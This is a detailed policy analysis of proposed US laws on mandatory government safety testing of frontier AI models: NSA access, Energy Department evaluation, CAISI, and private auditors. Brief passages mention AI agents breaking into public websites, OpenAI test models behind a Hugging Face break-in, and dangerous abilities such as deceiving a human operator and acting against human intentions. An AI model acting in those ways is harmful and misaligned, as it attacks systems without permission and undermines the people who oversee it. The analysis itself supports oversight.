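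A smaller part of the bill would have had the department run a program to evaluate and reduce risks, in consultation with the NSA, the Commerce Department and other agencies. The department would also have drawn up a list of dangerous abilities, including helping with nuclear weapons, writing malicious software, deceiving a human operator and acting against human intentions. The first item on the list was the ability to "generate information at a given classification level". A model could in principle piece together a secret from public facts, and few people outside the government could tell that it had.

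The bill would have told the department to develop test-beds and seek partnerships with companies, but a company could have declined. If the partnerships had produced good tests, some developers might have wanted to use them, and the bill would have paid for the expertise that compulsory testing needs. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the proposal to July 10, 2024, and lists it as applying mainly to the government. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

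The TEST AI Act, which Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, first introduced in 2023, also relied on cooperation. It would have had NIST and the Energy Department work together on AI test-beds, combining NIST's skill in measurement with the laboratories' computers. A test-bed gives an agency somewhere to run tests but no right to a company's model. S. 2938 would grant access to models but not the means to test them. A law that combined its access powers with the 2024 bill's funding would be stronger than either bill.

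### The push for a vote in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later Hawley argued in the Washington Post that testing before release should be mandatory for national-security reasons.

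The break-ins support the bill only in part, because S. 2938 does not restrict what a company does with a model internally. If the duties applied during training, officials might learn early that a model tended to attack systems it had no permission to enter, but they could not order the company to improve its test environment.

The leaders did not schedule a vote. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the election, and he warned against smothering American innovation. In the Senate, separate bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

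Some senators tried to pass their bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Republicans stopped two AI safety bills this way, and S. 2938 was not one of them. Lau and colleagues report the count of two, which almost certainly refers to these attempts:

- On September 16, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, that would have made AI companies build an emergency shutdown into their systems. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) names it as the AI Emergency Button Act.
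- On September 29, Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill from Warner. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

Warner's blocked bill is separate from S. 5061, which would send models to the NSA. The blocked bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. The board would have had access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

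Cruz blocked another AI bill on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That bill, from Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, would let people sue over AI-generated fakes, so it doesn't count as a bill on frontier model safety.

Paul objected mostly to the procedure. He thought it "crazy" for senators to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day, and wanted them to hear from people in the business and debate the rules first, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). That is a fair complaint about unanimous consent, which allows no amendments and hardly any debate, but a weaker argument against S. 2938 itself, whose stated purpose is to give Congress test data before it decides how to regulate. Still, the bill would impose duties and fines from the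 start.

Cruz said Warner's bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

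S. 2938 partly answers the first complaint, because the Energy Department could not set binding standards for models and would use third-party assessors where feasible. It does not address the second complaint, because it would leave state laws alone. As for haste, the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, received S. 2938 in September 2025 and so had a year to hear from the industry. The bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after that referral.

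Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's blocked bill, questioned whether companies preparing for enormous stock-market listings would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price. The administration's accord with the companies, signed that day, acknowledged that it might make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

### Whether the department is a suitable tester

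The Energy Department has a stake in AI's success. The 2024 bill's stated purpose was to "promote the use of artificial intelligence" in the department's work, and since November 2025 the department has led the Genesis Mission, a presidential program to speed up scientific research with AI. Officials who rely on a company's models for research may be reluctant to write a damning report about them. Congress faced this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s. Congress then split up the commission, giving regulation to a new agency and leaving the research and weapons work with the part that later became the Energy Department.

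The conflict matters less under S. 2938 than it would under an approval requirement, because the department's report would not decide whether a model could be released. It matters more for the oversight plan, because if the department recommended a licensing system, it might also recommend itself as the regulator. The bill does not require an outside body to review the plan, but Congress could ask for such a review.

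The sponsors have put more emphasis on the companies' conflict of interest. Blumenthal said that AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked basic testing, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. His argument is a good reason to prefer the Energy Department to a company that tests its own models, though it does not show that the department is the best tester. A developer can lose billions if its model fails a safety test, which is much more than a laboratory scientist has at stake.

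The department also has little experience regulating commercial software. It sets efficiency standards for household appliances and controls exports of some nuclear technology, but neither prepares it for a product whose maker may update it every few weeks. S. 2938 does not say when an update counts as a new system that must be tested again. Retesting every update would soon create a backlog at the laboratories, but if updates were never retested, a company could submit a weak early version and improve it after release.

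Hawley responds to doubts about a new program by saying that the government already does some of this testing and that his bill would add more process to it. That is persuasive for nuclear weapons, where NNSA has a track record. It is less persuasive for judging whether a company has complied and how large its fine should be, which are jobs for lawyers and inspectors. The department could hire them, but 90 days is very little time to do it.

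The November election may matter more to the bill than any of these objections. S. 2938 lapses on January 3 unless it passes first, and a reintroduced version would probably go back to the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the committee, wants mandatory federal standards and continuous testing, which should help the sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal. But the framework she released in October has NIST write the standards, so she may be more willing to accept compulsory testing than to put the Energy Department in charge of it.

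## What would the bill requiring access for the NSA do?

Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S. 5061, would make companies give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a new frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. King & Spalding calls this the first federal mandate of its kind. The bill could cover smaller models than S. 2938 does, because it defines frontier models by what they can do. Its fines start at a tenth of the rate in S. 2938, however, and a company could often avoid them. A company that met the deadline could release its model after 21 days, whatever the NSA had found.

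In a floor speech prepared for July 21, Warner said that the worst national-security failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis", according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) promises a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models. The bill's text is narrower, because it obliges companies to provide access but does not oblige the NSA to test any particular model.

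### Which models the bill covers

The Senate text applies to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger public health, public safety, national security or "national economic security". This covers a small model built for hacking, which could fall below the computing threshold in S. 2938, and a model that is dangerous only in biology, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out. It also covers systems that combine several models, so a company could not avoid the duty by having one model find software flaws and another write the code to exploit them.

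The bill does not define a high level of performance. Suppose a new model solves 60 percent of a set of hard hacking problems, while human experts average 50 percent and the best model on the market solves 70 percent. The new model's score is high compared with the experts' average but not compared with the other model's score. Either comparison would be defensible, and the choice would decide whether the law applied.

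The words "could be modified" cover a model that refuses to write malicious code but may do it well after some retraining. A definition based only on what the model does when it leaves the company would miss this. But the bill doesn't limit how much modification counts, and with enough data and chips, someone could make almost any large model better at hacking. Congress could fix this by counting only modifications that cost less than, for example, 1 percent of the original training.

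"National economic security" is also vague. It might cover only attacks on banks, or also a model that trades shares well enough to disrupt a market.

Developers would have to judge for themselves whether the law covered a model, and King & Spalding advises them to be ready to document their reasons. The bill makes no exception for an honest misjudgment, so a cautious company would probably submit every borderline model. The NSA could then spend much of its time on models that pose little danger.

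### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would put the definition into practice by developing a process of technical evaluations to determine which abilities count as high performance at dangerous tasks, and would reassess them periodically. It would also recommend practices to companies on cybersecurity, untrustworthy employees, spending on safety research and the technical summaries they publish about their models. It could not set binding standards, whereas the AI Safety Board in Warner's other bill, which Cruz blocked in September, could have.

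The heads of NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would also appoint experts from outside the government. The drafters clearly wanted some of these experts to be affiliated with AI companies and others not, but the bill, read literally, requires every one of them to be both.

The bill does not limit the Board's size, so a commerce secretary could appoint enough people to outvote everyone else. It also reserves no seat for the Energy Department or a health agency, which is odd because the definition covers nuclear and biological dangers. The secretary could partly make up for this by appointing a scientist from one of the weapons laboratories, whose employees work for contractors.

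Every member would need a Top Secret clearance, with access to intelligence sources where appropriate, and anyone denied one would lose the seat. The secretary could also remove a member by deciding, within 60 days of the appointment, that the member should not see classified information. The bill gives no criteria for this decision, so a secretary could use it to get rid of an independent-minded expert.

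The rules on conflicts of interest would be hard to apply. Board members would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". But any vote on which abilities count would affect every large developer. A strict reading would exclude the industry's experts from the Board's main work, and a loose reading would let them vote on rules for their own products.

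Even so, the Board would be a clear improvement on Executive Order 14409, which leaves the threshold to the NSA's director and a secret benchmark. The Board would have to announce its meetings and keep minutes, and could close a session only for reasons such as protecting classified or proprietary information. Outsiders could at least see who made the decisions and some of the argument behind them.

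The bill does not tie the access duty closely enough to the Board's work. The duty applies to any model that meets the definition in the law, whether or not the Board has said anything about similar models. The duty also has no start date, so it would normally apply from enactment. The Board would not have to meet until 120 days later and has no deadline for its evaluations, so for at least several months companies might have to guess whether the duty covers their models.

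Even a company that guessed correctly might have to delay a release. If it had planned to release a model ten days after enactment, it would have to wait at least 11 more days to give the NSA 21 days' access. Congress could solve both problems by starting the duty a month or two after the Board publishes its first criteria.

### What the NSA would get

A company would have to provide access to the model, including the "weights, configuration files, runtimes, or software libraries necessary to operate" it. (A runtime is the software that runs a model.) King & Spalding reads this as requiring everything on the list. A company would have only a weak argument that the word "or" lets it provide just one item, because nobody can run a model with only its configuration files.

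The bill is less clear about whether the company must hand over a copy of the weights. "Access" could mean letting NSA staff work with them on the company's own computers. That would be safer for the company, but classified tests need a system the government controls, so the NSA would probably insist on a copy.

The list omits the training data, the results of the company's own safety tests and any help from its engineers. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could ask for much of this. Without it, the NSA's testers might spend part of the 21 days repeating work the company had already done.

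Section 3 has no rules on how the NSA must guard the weights or when it must delete them. It also does not bar the NSA from using a submitted model in its own hacking operations. Sections 4 and 7 exempt information that companies share about AI incidents and foreign threats from public records requests and preserve its status as a trade secret, but neither protection extends to weights submitted under section 3. Companies might raise constitutional objections to handing over their property, and clear limits on how the NSA may use the weights would make the requirement easier to defend.

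The 21 days work as a waiting period. King & Spalding points out that the bill does not require tests to be finished before a model is released, set up a way to resolve disputes over results, or explain how a company would take part in a classified review.

### The test-bed for infrastructure operators

S. 5061 would also have the NSA run a test-bed, much like the one in the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. The intelligence bill lets a company decide whether outside researchers may test its model, but S. 5061 does not mention the company's consent. S. 5061 does not expressly order the NSA to put submitted models in the test-bed, but its rules on fines and registration imply that models will go there.

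Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, could use the test-bed to test their computer systems against an unreleased model. A bank might set up a copy of its payment software, let the model attack it and repair the weak points before criminals could get the same model. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, a bank gets early access to a model only if the developer and the government choose the bank as a trusted partner.

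Three weeks is very little time, because the NSA would have to install the model, the bank would have to reproduce its software in the test-bed, and both would want to use the model at the same time. Small utilities often lack the staff to take part. The bill's provision for companies that develop or maintain infrastructure operators' systems would probably protect them better, because one supplier's repair can reach hundreds of utilities.

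As written, that provision could let Microsoft, Google and Amazon examine a competitor's most valuable product before its release, because all three run systems that banks and utilities use and also build AI models. The NSA could limit them to asking the model questions or keep their AI staff out, but the bill requires neither. It only lets the NSA restrict what researchers publish, where necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

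Testing a strong hacking model on real software will also reveal flaws that nobody knew about. The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Section 6 of the bill would have the director of national intelligence report to Congress on how many flaws AI systems are finding and whether the speed of discovery changes the case for disclosure. The report would be useful, but the NSA would not have to disclose the flaws it found in the test-bed.

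The provision that creates the test-bed needs redrafting. It renumbers a fourth function of the AI Security Center, but Congress gave the center only three. Like the intelligence bill, it also relies on resources from the rescinded Executive Order 14110. Section 3 authorizes no money, although the NSA would have to subsidize private users.

### Guidance that companies may ignore

After testing, the NSA's director would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". Like the guidance in the Senate's intelligence bill, it would cover threats to the models and misuse by foreign actors, but not misuse by Americans. It would also leave out loss of control unless a foreign actor caused it. This scope is narrower than that of this bill's definition of a frontier model.

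A company would be free to ignore a warning from the NSA. But if the model later helped someone cause serious harm, the written warning could be powerful evidence against the company in court. The government might refuse to release the warning if it were classified. Most large developers would also want to fix a flaw they knew about. The guidance would have the least effect on a company that was racing a competitor and disagreed with the NSA about the danger.

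Section 3 does not require the NSA to report its results to Congress or the public. This is a serious weakness in a bill meant to prepare the country for a crisis, because lawmakers could not tell whether the NSA was finding dangers or whether companies were acting on the guidance.

### The registry

NIST would set up a registry of frontier models within 90 days of enactment, and companies would have to register a model before putting it on the market. When registering, they could attest that they had submitted the model to the NSA's test-bed. The bill describes the registry only as one of models "that are available to the public", so NIST might be able to keep the registry itself private, although King & Spalding describes it as public.

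NIST would also have to let a company contest the need to register. This is the nearest thing in the bill to an appeal over whether a model is covered, but the bill sets no deadline for it. A company that won would have a good argument that the access duty did not apply either, since both duties depend on the same definition, although the bill does not make that explicit. The bill's penalty applies only to the access duty, so there is no fine for failing to register.

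### Fines and the right to cure

If a company released a frontier model without giving the NSA access and sold it for 90 days, the minimum fine would be $9 million at $100,000 a day. At the $1 million a day in S. 2938, it would be $90 million.

The "right to cure" in S. 5061 could reduce the $9 million to nothing. If NIST's director determines that a company has broken the access duty, the director must notify the attorney general, who must then notify the company and give it seven days to comply before starting a case. To comply, the company must show that it has withdrawn the model and given the NSA access. If the notice arrived on day 83 and the company did both by day 90, it would have had 90 days of sales and would probably owe no fine. The bill does not explicitly cancel the earlier fines after a cure, but the right would be worth little if they still applied.

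This is fair to a company that honestly thought its model fell outside a vague definition, but it also lets a less honest company release its model first and submit it only when caught. Congress could deter this abuse and still protect honest companies by limiting the right to good-faith mistakes, or to one use per company.

Withdrawing a popular model would be expensive, however. The company would probably have to wait another 21 days before selling it again, because the access duty would apply to its return. If the model earned $5 million a day, the wait would cost $105 million in sales, equal to 1,050 days of minimum fines. The company might well prefer to keep selling and pay the fines. The minimum fine alone would not deter a company of that size, but the bill sets no maximum, so the actual fine could be much higher.

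A company that has broken the access duty owes the fine for every day its model is available without the NSA's "voluntary" guidance. Handing over the model late does not stop the fine, which runs until the NSA issues the guidance or the company withdraws the model. The NSA has no deadline for issuing the guidance. The table shows the effect, assuming in the first and third cases that the company never withdraws its model.

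| What happens | Minimum fine |
|---|---|
| The company sells the model for 90 days and never gives access | $9 million |
| The company sells it for 90 days, then withdraws it and gives access within seven days of the notice | Probably nothing |
| The company gives access 20 days before release, one day late, and the NSA issues guidance 100 days after getting access | $8 million |
| The company gives access on time, and the NSA never issues guidance | Nothing |

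The company in the third case was one day late, but it would be fined for the 80 days the NSA spent working and owe nearly as much as the company that never cooperated. The fourth company owes nothing because it met its only deadline. Congress could fix this by ending the fine 21 days after a late company gives access, which would give the NSA its full period and make the company pay only for its own delay.

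### Models that stay inside a company

A company would have to give the NSA access before it "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model. Selling access to a few selected customers would almost certainly count, even though the provision's heading refers to public release. The requirement does not seem to cover a model that only the company's own staff use.

The exception covers some of the models that officials would most want to see. Under S. 5061, OpenAI would have had no duty to show GPT-6.1 Astra to the NSA after deciding not to release it. The bill also would not have covered the OpenAI models responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. A company could also use a powerful internal model to train a weaker one for sale, and would have to submit only the weaker one, if the bill's definition covered it.

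Extending the duty to internal models would be hard because a company produces many versions of a model during training, and the NSA could not examine them all. A workable rule might apply the duty when more than a small group of employees first uses a model, or when the model is first used with internet access, since its mistakes can then affect outsiders.

### Open-weight models and foreign developers

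Unlike the administration's framework, S. 5061 does not exempt open-weight models. A developer might argue that giving weights away is not commerce, but courts read "commerce" broadly, and companies often publish free models to attract paying customers.

The access duty would impose little burden on a developer that already plans to publish its model's weights in three weeks. The benefit would be large, because the NSA would get its only chance to examine the model before anyone could copy and alter it.

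The penalties are poorly suited to models whose weights can be downloaded. The fine applies while a model "controlled by" the violator is available, and a developer could argue that it lost control once other people had downloaded the weights. To cure a violation, the developer must withdraw the model from commerce, which it can't do with copies on thousands of other computers. A judge might accept that removing the official download page was enough, but the copies already downloaded would still pose a danger.

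The bill doesn't exempt foreign companies either, so in principle a Chinese company that offered a frontier model to American customers would have to give its weights to the NSA first. Few would do so willingly, and the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. If the model was open-weight, the NSA could download it on the day of release, but it would not have had the 21 days of access before then.

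The bill's duties might then fall on American companies that offer the Chinese model to their own customers. The bill assigns those duties to a model's "provider" but does not define the word. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model or a startup that retrains one could be a provider. Each could easily hand over weights that were already public, but might then have to wait 21 days, even if the NSA had finished testing the same model for another company. Congress could avoid this by defining "provider" and letting one submission cover everyone who offers an unchanged model.

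### The bill's prospects

In August, S. 5061 had no cosponsors and no recorded action after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form this session, but expected some of the issues in Warner's package to return in 2027.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents*, 2026). If Warner becomes chair of the Intelligence Committee, he could put the requirement to give the NSA access in that committee's annual bill, but the Risk Board at NIST fits better under the Commerce Committee. Moving only that requirement would give the NSA access but leave companies without the board that is supposed to tell them which models to submit.

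## What would the bills built on the Commerce Department's testing center do?

The House proposals that grew out of CAISI's work would not force developers to let the government test their models. One bill would write CAISI into law and let it run classified tests, but only on models that companies volunteer. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to open their systems to private auditors but would give no government agency the right to test a model. Senate negotiators discussed compulsory government testing together with a power to block unsafe models, but their talks stalled in September 2026 before they had published a text.

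### What a law would give CAISI

The least demanding proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363. It would require the commerce secretary to establish a testing center in NIST, called the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and to appoint its director within three months. CAISI now exists only at the secretary's discretion. Under the bill, a later secretary could not lawfully abolish the center, although the law would expire after five years.

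The director would have to create a process for "voluntary agreements" with companies, covering "classified and unclassified evaluations" of risks to national or economic security. CAISI's agreements already allow for classified testing, so the bill would mostly make current practice permanent. The director would also have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, but none of them would have to provide experts or share classified information.

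Some less prominent provisions might have more effect. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, so it could not easily leave CAISI out of an arrangement like the one in Executive Order 14409. The center would have to publish a definition of the systems it covers within 180 days, whereas the NSA's threshold is secret. The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This power would probably not have prevented this year's pause in publication, because the secretary chooses the director and the bill does not protect the director from dismissal.

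Companies that take part would get strong protection for the information they share. It would be exempt from public records requests, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. A company would therefore risk less by sharing an unflattering test result. But if the result revealed a serious danger, officials might have to find the same evidence elsewhere before they could act.

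The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit of 15 on technical experts hired outside the normal federal pay rules. The limit is badly worded because, read literally, it covers everyone the secretary appoints under the same subsection, including the center's ordinary staff.

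The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI that does AI research. The full House is not known to have voted on it. The committee's vote is good evidence that both parties want a testing center, but it shows little about whether they would make testing mandatory, because the bill denies the center any power to regulate.

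### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan had started with a much larger plan. On June 4, they and four other members released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft covering subjects from frontier models to AI lessons in schools. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft's section on CAISI to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, an older bipartisan measure.

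Under the draft, CAISI would have evaluated models and licensed private auditors. It would have based its evaluations on "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and on the auditors' reports, so no company would have had to submit a model to the government. The director would have consulted the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies in developing the test methods. The CAISI section did not mention classified tests, which H.R. 9363 expressly allows.

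Large developers would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them and give it sufficient access to their materials, according to the sponsors' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would have received the auditors' findings and could have referred violations to the attorney general. But another clause barred every level of government from regulating developers or evaluators using information they had given CAISI. Read literally, that clause could have prevented any agency from using CAISI's proof of a violation.

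The draft was the most financially generous of these proposals. It would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. CAISI could have spent the fees without an appropriation, which would have protected it from yearly budget fights. But CAISI's statute would have expired after three years.

Some in the industry objected to what one critic called an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Over the next seven weeks, the sponsors moved parts of the draft into separate bills. H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law. On July 23, the same six members introduced revised audit rules as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

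H.R. 9925 does not mention CAISI. It gives oversight to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The under secretary could ask CAISI for technical help but would not have to.

### Who would audit the developers

The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, uses the same threshold, but the FRONTIER Act expressly counts any later retraining toward it. The under secretary could raise the threshold but could not lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less computation. A company's duties would grow with its size.

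| Type of developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model no later than its release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | The duties above, plus publishing a safety framework and hiring an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
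| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | All the duties above, plus hiring a government-licensed auditor to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A licensed auditor could demand "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else it reasonably needed. It would report to the company and the under secretary at least every six months. It would also examine models that only the company's own staff use, which Warner's S. 5061 does not cover. A company that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum fine in S. 2938.

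These provisions would not create pre-deployment testing by the government. The auditor would be a private organization that the developer chose and paid, and it could base much of its assessment on the developer's own test results. The bill does not require an assessment before each release, so a developer could release a new model between reports. The under secretary could order an extra assessment, for instance to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding, but a private auditor would carry it out.

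The bill also gives the auditors no access to classified information, which it mentions only in connection with reports to Congress. An auditor could hire a subcontractor whose staff had security clearances, but the NSA or the Energy Department would still have to agree to share what it knew.

The auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss would be $1 billion, so the model would pass. If the disaster would instead cost $2 trillion, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence, and a very useful model could pass despite being very dangerous.

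The auditors' incentives are mixed. The under secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke the license of an auditor that vouched for an inadequately protected model. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The system would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year from the first suitable license to hire an auditor. The first report could arrive six months after that. Even if the first license were issued as soon as the rules were ready, this would be about two years after enactment.

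### Stopping a dangerous model

The one strong government power in the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licensed auditor that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

A company would not need approval to release a model. It would be up to the secretary to intervene, first with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then with a renewable final order lasting 90 days. The company could ask the department for a hearing on the provisional order, but except for constitutional claims, it could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

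The secretary might have little evidence for a provisional order, because the bill doesn't require a technical assessment and gives the government no right to test the model first. If Congress also passed H.R. 9363, companies could argue that its limits on regulatory use barred the secretary from relying on information they had given CAISI voluntarily. Congress could solve this by exempting emergency orders from those limits.

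The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action as of early September.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

The Senate draft would have gone further. Its negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Companies and advocacy groups had seen a text and were sending comments to Senate staff, but the public had not seen it, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Public accounts of the draft come from people involved in the talks, and its terms were still changing.

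Developers would have had a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those steps and sent government auditors to test the products. This access requirement would probably have given CAISI much of the work. Rozen could not establish which steps would count as reasonable.

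The government could also have blocked the release of some models it considered unsafe, and companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If officials had to persuade a judge before stopping a release, the company could sell the model during a slow case, but if they could stop the release first, a slow case would keep the model off the market.

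In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Senate colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department and required developers of the most powerful models to get a license before release. Companies would therefore have needed approval, whereas the 2026 negotiators were discussing a power to object. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

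The 2026 talks had some momentum at first. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about AI, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Gold's sources thought that the bill was the only one that could pass before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week.

By September 11, the senators were again disagreeing over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). They disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. On September 14, Trump suggested that existing law was sufficient, which implied that he might not sign a bill even if the senators agreed on one.

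Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety. At the end of September, he told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up the bill until after the election. The senators are not known to have introduced the bill since.

### The cost of overriding state laws

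The June draft, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft all paired new federal duties with limits on state AI laws. A single national rule appeals to companies and can make them more willing to accept audits. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, presented uniform standards as one of the bill's advantages, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

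Pairing testing with preemption of state laws loses votes among lawmakers who want strong oversight and already have some of it from the states, even if they support the testing provisions. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper thought it could displace three existing state laws on frontier developers. Trahan had already faced significant opposition over the idea, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

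The FRONTIER Act narrows the override of state law to catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, but drops the three-year limit. It would stop states from adopting new rules requiring developers to give outside auditors access to their models or weights for catastrophic-risk checks. Supporters of government testing would give up the option of such state rules in exchange for a federal bill that relies on private auditors.

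## Could the government compel testing under laws it already has?

No existing law plainly lets the government make a company submit a model for testing before selling it to Americans. The Defense Production Act lets officials demand information, and the Biden administration used it in 2024 to get developers' own test results. Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to a model, and their use in June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market worldwide. No court has ruled on either use.

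### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 demand

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could steer private industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". They can do this only when they need the information to administer the act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Willful refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

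Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of their red-team tests. On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers to report this information, "especially AI safety test results". This is the clearest case of the federal government using an existing law to make AI companies disclose what their tests found.

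In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed making the demand a regular reporting requirement. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months, would have had to report every quarter and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. BIS tied the rule to defense by arguing that the military and its suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were safe and reliable.

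Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the demand, and Commerce never finalized the rule. Section 705 did not change, so a president could make the same demand under a new order.

### Reporting tests and submitting to them

A company that must report its own tests has to disclose only what it tested for. If its staff never asked the model about a particular step in making a nerve agent, they have no result to report. They also cannot ask the secret questions that NNSA and the NSA would use. The 2024 demand therefore gave officials useful information about developers' work but could not replace a classified test.

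Government lawyers could argue that section 705 goes further, because a model's weights are "property" that officials may inspect. A developer would reply that the word appears beside books, records and premises, and that inspecting something means examining it as it is, whereas testers who spend three weeks trying to get weapons advice out of a model are running an experiment. The test would also have to serve the purposes of the act. Checking whether the armed forces can rely on a model fits those purposes fairly well, but checking whether a terrorist could misuse it is harder to justify under them.

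A judge might accept the broader reading for a model the military already uses. Even then, section 705 does not let officials delay a release, so the company could start selling the model while officials were still inspecting it.

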